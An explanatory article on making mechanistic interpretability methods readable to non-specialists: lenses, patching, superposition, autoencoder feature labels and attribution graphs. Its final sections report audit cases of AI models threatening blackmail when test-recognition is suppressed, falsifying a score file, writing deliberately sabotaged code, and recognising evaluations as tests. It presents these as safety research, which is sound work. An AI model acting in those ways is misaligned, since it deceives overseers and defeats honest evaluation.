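# Making Mechanistic Interpretability Readable to Non-Specialists, and What That Does for Public Debate on AI Safety

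## What it means to look inside a language model, and to be able to read the result

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, by examining and altering its internal parts. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training process but do not directly specify what a model learns from it, so even they can say little about how it arrives at an answer. Many researchers hope that looking inside will help with safety, for instance by exposing a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Understanding their results usually requires a background in machine learning. Non-specialists are people without that background, including many experts in other fields, such as lawyers, doctors, journalists and legislators.

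The field grew out of the 2020 "Circuits" programme, in which Chris Olah and colleagues treated a neural network as a set of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's ideas to the 1980s; the name caught on later, as separate groups working on language and vision converged.

### What lies behind a chatbot's reply

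A chatbot's language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and software splits the prompt into tokens before the model reads it. Each model has its own way of splitting text. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its learned numbers.

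The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model, has 34 layers and lists of 2,560 numbers; the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers. The list that a model holds at one layer and one token position is an activation. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

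h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the activation after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are what the two parts of that layer contribute. The first part, attention, brings in information from other token positions, but never from later ones. The second, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. Each run uses only the text so far and the fixed numbers from training. The model also predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, including in the middle of the user's question, but a chat window doesn't show these predictions.

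One run therefore fills a grid, with a column for each token, a row for each layer and an activation in every cell. For a ten-token prompt, the 34 layers of the small Gemma model give 340 cells and about 870,000 numbers. Anyone who has downloaded the model can print them all, but the printout would explain nothing, partly because single numbers rarely stand for single concepts. The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

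### Explaining a decision by its inputs, or by its mechanism

Better-known explanation tools, such as SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, work from the outside. They are forms of input attribution, which means they estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, such as which line of a loan application counted against the applicant or which region of an X-ray counted towards a diagnosis. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), input attribution is used to study why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability is used to study how it solves a whole class of problems.

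Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", input attribution would presumably show that "Colosseum" mattered most, which is already obvious. A mechanistic account has to show where in the grid the model gets from the landmark to its city, and by what steps. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and makes causal claims, which requires intervening on those internals as well as describing them.

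In the July 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program. Nanda described the field's core hypothesis as the idea that models learn algorithms people could understand, but that training does not reward models for making them legible. Nanda's example is a one-layer network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Without being programmed to, the network learned to convert each number into an angle and add by composing rotations around a circle. Nanda checked this account by removing parts of the network. Removing what the algorithm needs badly damaged performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

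### Reading a cell, then changing it

Researchers can rarely give an account that complete of a large model, but one small example shows the two basic steps, reading and altering. It comes from PatchLens, a browser interface that Lincroft and colleagues built for non-specialists, and it runs on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Unaltered, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

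The logit lens reads an activation from partway up the stack by applying the model's final scoring step to it, as if that layer were the last. The result often makes sense because every layer adds to the same running list. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, at layer 20, over the token "Tower", the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. These rankings cannot depend on the later words "is in the city of", because attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones.

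A reading of this kind is an approximation and can mislead. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by layer 30, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word. The lens also works badly on some models. In one demonstration in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave nothing interpretable below layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a learned correction for each layer succeeded on the same text. Gibberish in a cell is therefore poor evidence that the model holds no information at that point.

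Activation patching does the altering. It needs two prompts and three runs:

1. The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations.
2. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt, which gives "Rome".
3. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 overwrites the activation over "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved activation from "Tower". Everything downstream then recomputes.

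The third run ends in "Paris", even though its prompt still names the Colosseum, because the later tokens draw on the landmark's column through attention, and that column now contains the tower's activation.

The patch showed that something in the cell was enough to change the answer, which makes it hard to argue that "Paris" was a mere association, present at "Tower" but without effect. Lincroft and colleagues write that the learner has shown the output to depend on the tokens the learner read in the cell. That claims slightly more than the experiment shows. A patch copies the whole activation, thousands of numbers, and the lens turned only some part of it into "France" and "Paris". The answer may have changed because of that part, or because of something else about the tower that the lens does not show.

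### Present in the model, or used by it

A narrower edit can separate these possibilities. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used one on the small Gemma model with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". They read the grid with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. "Texas" appeared over "Dallas" from layer 6 and over the last word, "is", from layer 23. The model seems to work out the state first and then the capital, and either cell seems to be enough evidence of this.

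Zahedi and colleagues then edited only the component of the activation that reads as "Texas", replacing it with "California". Over "Dallas", at layer 21, this changed the answer to "Sacramento". Over "is", the same edit made the model answer "California", even though the correct answer is a capital. Across 40 pairs of American examples, the edit at the city's name produced the new state's capital 92% of the time at its best layer. At the last token, it did so at most 8% of the time at any layer. The model computes the capital from the "Texas" over "Dallas", not the one over "is", although the two look alike on a map of lens readings.

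Observing a model's internal state shows that information is there in a form the method can decode. Intervening on that state tests whether the model's output depends on that information. Zahedi and colleagues identify two mistakes people can make when reading a map of decoded words. One is assuming that the model uses a word because it is readable, and the other is assuming that whatever the model uses will be readable.

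Interventions have a trap of their own, which is timing. When Zahedi and colleagues copied the whole "Dallas" cell from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed at every layer up to 24 and at none from 25 on. By then the later tokens had already taken what they needed. An experimenter who tried only layer 30 would have concluded, wrongly, that the city's name plays no part. (All of this comes from one small model, on questions it answers correctly, so the layer numbers should not carry over to other models. The trap probably does.)

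### How little one patch proves

The Paris patch involves one cell and one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues point out that it does not show the model stores the information only in that cell, or that the same cell would matter for another pair of landmarks.

The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Using an Italian translation instead locates the parts that respond to the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall. Patching can't reveal how the model handles what the two prompts share, so the Eiffel Tower experiment doesn't show how the model recognises that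 the sentence calls for a city.

Showing that an activation is enough to produce an answer also doesn't show that it is necessary. Suppose two components can each supply the answer alone. Inserting the right activation into either one restores the answer, but corrupting either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies it. Real models contain such backups. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups restored about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled the main component, so the main component looked much less important than it was.

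Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across layers, positions and prompts. Meng and colleagues did so for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They garbled the subject of each statement with random noise, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the loss it recovered. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The Paris patch fits this pattern, since "Tower" and "um" are also the last tokens of subjects' names. Its agreement with a pattern that others had established over many prompts is a better reason to believe the result than the patch alone.

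Patching one component might move a model's preference for the right answer by half a point, but that effect could differ if an earlier component had changed as well. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one site at a time, even if every site is covered, generally cannot establish whether it would. Explanations of whole circuits often assume that the effect would stay the same. For an idealised model with simple linear connections, they prove that one-at-a-time patching leaves more undetermined as the circuit grows, from 30% of the dimensions of the hypotheses they consider with two sites to 71.4% with five. They also tested the assumption on one link in a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, and it held up well. Changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median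 run, a result they treat as exploratory.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) matches each type of evidence to the type of claim it can support. Observations support claims about associations between a model's parts and its behaviour. Interventions support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts, such as the average change in a token's probability. Claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody ran remain largely unverifiable. Barez and colleagues add that showing that an edit changes a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour.

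### Three senses of "accessible"

More accessible interpretability can mean that more people have the model and tools to run an analysis, can read its output, or know what conclusion the output supports. A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

Analyzing a model requires access to its activations, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have. Open-weight models provide that access, but the hardware needed depends on the model's size. A laptop can run the small Gemma model, taking one to four seconds per prompt in the viewer that Zahedi and colleagues built, while a model with 70 billion learned numbers needs far larger machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, runs such models remotely for people who can write the code.

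Someone can have all of that and still be unable to read the results. Before designing their interface, Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a notebook that ran the logit lens on a Llama model. The students got it to work, but ten of them had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual format for the results, and participants struggled to relate the heatmaps to the model. Patching results usually appear as line plots over layers, which require even more background to read.

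A person can read the output without knowing what conclusions it supports. One of the students gave the model a list of gendered pairs ending in "actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers before the model output something else. The student could read this but was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". That was the right reaction to a single prompt and a method that only observes. The two cells marked "Texas" are a clearer example of the same difficulty, since anyone who reads English can read both, but only the edit shows which one the model uses.

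Specialists have an advantage, but not a complete answer. In November 2026, Kadu and colleagues were still working out what one of the field's standard experiments can establish. Neither the logit lens nor activation patching displays the limits of its conclusion alongside the result. A researcher supplies them from experience, while a newcomer looking at the same screen sees only that "Paris" has replaced "Rome".

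## Why the results are hard for non-specialists to read

The Eiffel Tower experiment is about as readable as mechanistic interpretability gets, because the logit lens returns ordinary words and the right answers are common knowledge. But many published results are about things with no everyday name, so a reader has to learn what the thing is before judging whether the result is sound.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

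A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output is a single number. Some neurons can be understood by noting what makes them respond. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees that this neuron is active knows only that the picture probably contains a cat or a car.

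Language models are even harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons matching a single clean feature seem to be rare in them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

The standard explanation is superposition, and a case with two neurons is enough to show how it works. Suppose a network has to store three colours in two numbers. The two numbers fix a point on a flat sheet, and each colour gets a direction on that sheet. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, place the directions 120 degrees apart, which is as far from one another as three directions can be:

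red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read how much of a colour a point contains, multiply the point's coordinates by that colour's coordinates and add the two products. Pure red at strength 1 reads as 1 for red, but also as −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue, although neither is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a simple step repairs this. Replacing every negative reading with zero, an operation known as ReLU, leaves exactly the right answer. The repair gets worse as more colours appear together:

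| Colours present at strength 1 | Readings for red, green, blue | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two colours at full strength, the readings show the right ones, but at half their strength. With all three at full strength, the directions cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from a blank sheet. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. The scheme works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since any one passage involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

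The first of the two neurons gives 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. It is polysemantic because it responds to all three colours. No one could tell from its value which colour was there.

Larger networks can keep the interference much smaller. With d features in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions cannot fall below √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three colours on a sheet, but only about 0.015 for 16,384 features in 3,584 dimensions. A large model can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, with little interference between the features. As a result, a person who examines the neurons one at a time learns little from them.

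Superposition remains a hypothesis, and some researchers challenged it in 2026. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that the same neuron can also respond to two features that do not overlap, if the features are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons.

### How a feature gets its name

Researchers usually handle polysemantic neurons with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a few features from a long list. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight Google model, using an autoencoder published on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

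1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect its activations at one layer. Here each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, x.
2. They train an encoder to turn x into a longer list f, here of 16,384 numbers, and a decoder to turn f back into an approximation of x. In symbols, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂, where training sets the W's and b's. Training penalises poor reconstruction and also penalises activity in f, so that typically fewer than 1% of its entries differ from zero.
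3. Each position in f is now a feature. It has a serial number and no name.
4. To name it, researchers gather stretches of text on which it is active. Kim and colleagues used 20 for each feature, five from each of four bands of strength.
5. A language model reads these examples and writes a short description of what they share. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" becomes "mathematics", and one active on "freind" and "adress" becomes "misspellings".
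6. A language model then receives the description and has to pick out the texts, or the words in them, on which the feature is active. Its success becomes the label's score, with 0.5 for guessing.

A feature can be labelled and graded without a person looking at it. These autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and studies that check them by hand usually check about a hundred. Kim and colleagues had three language models write labels for each feature, and one of the three, Llama 3.1 70B, also graded all the labels. With no correct labels to compare against, they treat agreement among the labellers as a sign of reliability, but accept that the models may agree because they share a bias.

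Step 2 also loses some of the information in the model's activations, and the lost part gets no label because no feature represents it. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, and it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Labels that mislead

Readers usually see only a feature's label, such as "references to coffee". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested labels like this on Llama 3.1 8B, with mixed results. One feature at layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fit its label well. It was active around coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

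Another feature, at layer 29, had the label "references to coffee". It was active on "coffee", but also on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature evidently tracks the letters "coff". The two labels are near-synonyms, and nothing in their wording indicates which one to believe. (Ronge and colleagues chose examples and did not measure how often labels fail, so their results show that the problem exists and leave its size open.)

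*SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a similar case. An existing method had labelled a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but the feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles, and other texts written to fit the label failed to activate it. The mistake is easy to make because "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label correctly described the examples.

A label can also fit every example and still mislead, because the feature can be inactive where the concept is present. This can happen through feature absorption. The word "short" begins with S, so a feature for words beginning with S and a feature for "short" should both be active on it. But training penalises each active feature, and an autoencoder can reduce the penalty without worsening its reconstruction by using the "short" feature to represent both facts. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues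 review, found this in the small model Gemma-2-2B. The S-words feature was inactive on "short", and disabling the "short" feature at that word sharply weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. Across many autoencoders, their measure of absorption averaged up to about 35%, though only for spelling tasks and with thresholds they had set by hand. A reader who took an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty could be making the same mistake, with much more serious consequences.

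A reader's sense that a label fits is weak evidence that the label describes something the model uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions inside BERT, an older language model. Some directions were the network's own coordinates and others were random. Shi and colleagues report that people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for real coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. Texts that lie close together inside a model tend to have something in common whichever direction one looks in, so people can see a pattern whether or not the model uses that direction.

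In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that labels are superficial because they are inferred from a feature's outside behaviour, and they train a model to describe a feature from its direction alone. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, goes further and argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter that matches nothing in its input or output. If a language model contains features like that, example texts will not reveal what they are for. The essay also describes some features in small models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical circuit, although the ordinary text that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower role.

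Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They regret that the field's own papers have often failed to do this, so researchers as well as non-specialists have taken labels at face value.

### What an attribution graph asks of its reader

Labels matter more when researchers link them into an explanation. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer to a particular prompt. To draw one, researchers first replace parts of the model with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. They then draw arrows from each feature to the later features it strengthens or weakens. The approximation is never exact, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold the difference between the transcoders'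 output and the real model's on that prompt.

The result looks like a flow chart but is harder to read correctly, because every box has a label of the kind just described. If nine in ten labels were right, and mistakes fell independently, all the labels on a path through five features would be right only 59% of the time. Researchers also hold the model's attention patterns fixed when they build the graph, so its arrows can show what information moved between words but not why the model drew on those words.

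The error nodes are easy to overlook because there is nothing to read in them. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built graphs for an 18-layer model with ten million features. By the measure reported in Shi and colleagues' survey, 39% of the influence from prompt to answer passed through at least one error node. In another study in that survey, Marks and colleagues removed some of the errors from a circuit, and its performance fell severely. A graph can therefore reproduce the model's answer exactly while leaving much of the computation behind it unexplained.

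Researchers who drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they called this an impression that was hard to quantify. The published examples presumably come from that quarter, so readers who know the method only from those examples may overestimate how often it works.

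### Thirteen philosophers and a notebook

Lincroft and colleagues watched philosophy students struggle with something much simpler, a logit lens notebook. The students were attending an AI summer school, where most of them first encountered the inner workings of language models. After the tutorial, each investigated a question of their own.

Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found signs of something interesting. One student tried a "roses are red" verse and saw near-rhymes such as "uu" and "aroo" in the middle layers before the model produced a proper rhyme. This took two attempts, because the model first output a more common word that didn't rhyme.

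None of this led to conclusions that the students could generalise. Their unfamiliarity with heatmaps was one obstacle, but Lincroft and colleagues identify experimental design as the main one. The students could ask a question and write a prompt for it, but they struggled to design a set of prompts whose results would answer it. One student produced so many prompt variants that there were too many graphs to look at.

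The students also had trouble deciding how much to trust the method. Several declined to give an opinion of interpretability techniques, or based their trust in the logit lens on their interactions with the workshop's facilitators rather than on its output. That is reasonable in a classroom, but someone who saw the same heatmap in a news story would have no facilitators to rely on.

Most of the students said they better understood how models generate text. Some became more confident in explaining it and others less, and those who became less confident had started out the most confident. One of them, who had a background in computer science, came away thinking "I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as recalibration, since the same students were making competent observations. They may be right, but the most confident students' ratings also had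 the most room to drop, and with thirteen participants and no test of knowledge, the pattern could mean very little.

### When nothing happens

Lincroft and colleagues derived five challenges in adapting these methods for a wider audience from the workshop and earlier research. Internal states have no human-readable form, an intervention is only one part of an experiment, and an informative result can look like a malfunction. Results also need separate justification, and the model under study differs from the AI tools people know.

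The malfunction problem is probably the least familiar of these outside research. Suppose a learner patches a cell and the answer stays the same. A researcher would count this as a result, because it suggests that the information was elsewhere or that the model had already copied it to later words, and it helps in choosing the next cell to try. The learner may not be able to tell whether the model doesn't use that cell, the two prompts were a poor match, or the software has failed.

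When ten philosophy students tried the first full version of PatchLens, two lost confidence in it after prompts that ended with a stray space gave misleading output. The team fixed the bug that caused this, but other oddities come from the method itself. If a prompt ends at the end of a sentence, the next token is punctuation, and if an answer takes several tokens, only a fragment of a word appears. A person who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the model was confused about the subject.

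### A model that doesn't chat

The students in the workshop repeatedly found that the model didn't work the way they expected. They were puzzled that it predicted a next token at every position in the prompt, and discussing this took up much of the session. Several doubted that the exercise applied to their questions at all, because they were using a base model, which is trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. It could not hold a conversation or, as one student put it, "output bodies of text".

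The doubt was partly justified. A base model lacks the training that makes an assistant follow instructions, and it lacks the memory and tools that commercial products add. These differences can change what researchers find inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-style text had them. Somebody who looked for refusal with the first kind would find very little and might conclude that the model had no such mechanism.

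Professional critics have the same problem. Ronge and colleagues wanted to test Anthropic's published claims about features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they had no access to that model's internals, so they used an open Llama model instead. They therefore had to assume that different models develop similar features. They state this assumption openly and call their results indicative. Headline writers usually make the same assumption when they describe what goes on "inside AI", but they seldom say so.

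### What better presentation could remove

PatchLens suggests how much good design can help. It puts the lens's words on a grid of layers and positions and dims the cells that could not have affected the selected one. Its guided exercises use prompts the team has checked in advance, and stray spaces no longer matter. Each view has a plain explanation beside the result of what it does and doesn't establish, because Lincroft and colleagues expect people not to read caveats placed anywhere else. They offer only a warning at the start about the difference between a research model and an assistant, which they think design cannot remove.

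Some choices that make Lincroft and colleagues' teaching tool clear also make it less accurate or less like real research. It uses the plain logit lens because this works on any model their server offers and needs less explaining, although corrected versions are more accurate. To keep the concept clear, it lets users patch only one cell at a time, while researchers sweep across many. Every guided prompt is known to work, so a beginner's first experiments succeed far more often than a researcher's do. These choices are sensible for teaching, but a person who had used nothing else might form too high an opinion of the method.

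Better displays would also help readers judge feature labels and attribution graphs. If a feature's page showed weak activations as well as strong ones, readers would have a fair chance of noticing that a feature labeled "coffee" also activates weakly on "coffin". An attribution graph could show how much of its influence runs through error nodes, which represent the computation that the features don't capture. Neither change would explain what that uncaptured computation does.

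Some features may have no good label. Kim and colleagues distinguish bad descriptions, which a better prompt or model might correct, from bad features. Some bad features activate on texts with no coherent pattern, and others split a single concept arbitrarily. Even interpretability researchers, for whom they built their system, cannot tell from a score whether the description or the feature is bad. A clearer label on a bad feature would be easier to read, but readers would also be more likely to believe it.

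## Methods that turn a model's internal states into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 need no labelling step, because their output is already in words. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of single words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns it into a few short paragraphs. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page can try the lens on an open-weight model, and the same site hosts an NLA demonstration. A person with no training can therefore get a reading and understand every word of it. The two methods differ a good deal in how far their readings should be believed.

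### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens works badly where an intermediate layer encodes things differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used to find "Texas" over "Dallas", adds a translation step. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build the translation from the way a model responds to small changes:

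1. They run the model on a prompt and pick a layer and a position. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in that activation would change each number in the last layer's activations, at the same position and at every later one. The result is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts. This leaves one table for each layer. For the small Gemma model it would have 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns.
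3. To read an activation, they multiply it by the table for its layer, apply the model's usual final scoring step and list the words with the highest scores.

In symbols, with t for a position and t′ for the same position or a later one:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

scores = W · norm(J(l) h(l))

Here W is the table the model uses to score its vocabulary, and norm is a rescaling it always applies before scoring. If J(l) left the activation unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

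The slopes from one prompt mostly reflect what the model is doing with a concept in that prompt. Averaging across prompts removes this effect and leaves the model's general tendency to say the word, now or later. A word can therefore rank high even when the model isn't about to say it. For example, when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, "ERROR" appears in the list.

The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only words that are single tokens. Many models split numbers into digits, so the lens would have no entry for "twenty-two" even if such a model had worked it out, as Nanda (2026) points out in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned.

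### Swapping one word for another

The researchers tested whether the model uses the words the lens shows by editing the patterns behind them. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes a test in which they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer," that word was at the top of the lens's list. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern in the activation with an equally strong rugby pattern and changed nothing else, Claude answered "rugby."

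The next test used a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, Claude answered 6. They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way while Claude processed prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and it answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

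Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, says that anyone who claims to have found a concept inside a model should provide a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. The swaps address the last two, which researchers often don't test when they label features.

Another possible explanation is that the pattern for "France" resembles the pattern for "Paris", so that inserting "China" pushes the model straight towards "Beijing" with no intermediate step. In that case, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the country worked much better in the middle layers. Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He found the two swaps about equally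 effective on some prompts but still thought the evidence for stored intermediate steps was strong. The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* records an unsuccessful attempt on a much older one.

A swap of "Spanish" for "French" showed how much the lens leaves out. After reading a Spanish passage, Claude now named its language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Something in the model still registered the language, and the lens gave no access to it. According to Anthropic, the patterns that the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. (Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small part works as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness.)

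### The lens in safety audits

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive in this test. One possible reason is that it recognizes the scenario as fictional. Before the model had written anything, the lens's list already contained "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" and "blackmail" for the emails about the affair. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

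If the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, the test is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Nanda considers this experiment less reliable than the spider one because suppressing the patterns also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and writing this may itself change how the model acts. Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, since the model had refrained from blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

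The second case comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" as it decided on the edit. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended the figures to look plausible. That may be right, but a single word comes without a sentence to show how it is meant, and "data manipulation" is also the ordinary programming term for editing data. The transcript already showed the falsification, and the lens added only a suggestion about intent.

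The third case has the best control. Researchers trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests where the model's output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. The lens showed no such words for an unmodified model.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the lens would catch a problem that a reader of the transcript would miss. One commenter on Nanda's review tested this on a small Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behavior, and a method that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens gave few false alarms on control inputs, where there was nothing hidden to detect.

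### From an activation to a paragraph and back

An NLA produces sentences, which can express much more than a list of words. It can state that someone is testing the model, or that a figure is wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads a text. The researchers save one of its activations, h.
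2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, receives only the description. From this it produces a new activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible.

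The standard score for the round trip is the share of variance recovered:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the model can't do this, and the verbalizer at first produces nonsense, so the researchers begin with examples. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a snippet of text stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the lists back into activations. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor come closest to the original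 activation. A penalty keeps the wording from drifting too far from the examples.

No stage of the process checks whether the verbalizer's descriptions are true, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare them with. The round trip is a substitute for that check.

### What the descriptions revealed

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 often declined without writing anything about being tested, but the NLA produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model didn't mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

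These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and marked the transcript as aware if the description of any one clearly referred to a test. If 0.6% of descriptions were false alarms, and these fell independently, about 26% of transcripts would contain at least one, which is enough to be marked as aware. The low figure for real conversations makes false alarms an unlikely explanation, but benchmark problems look more like tests than ordinary conversations do, and may produce more of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the figures are useful only for comparing conditions, and that 20% on their measure does not mean a 20% belief.

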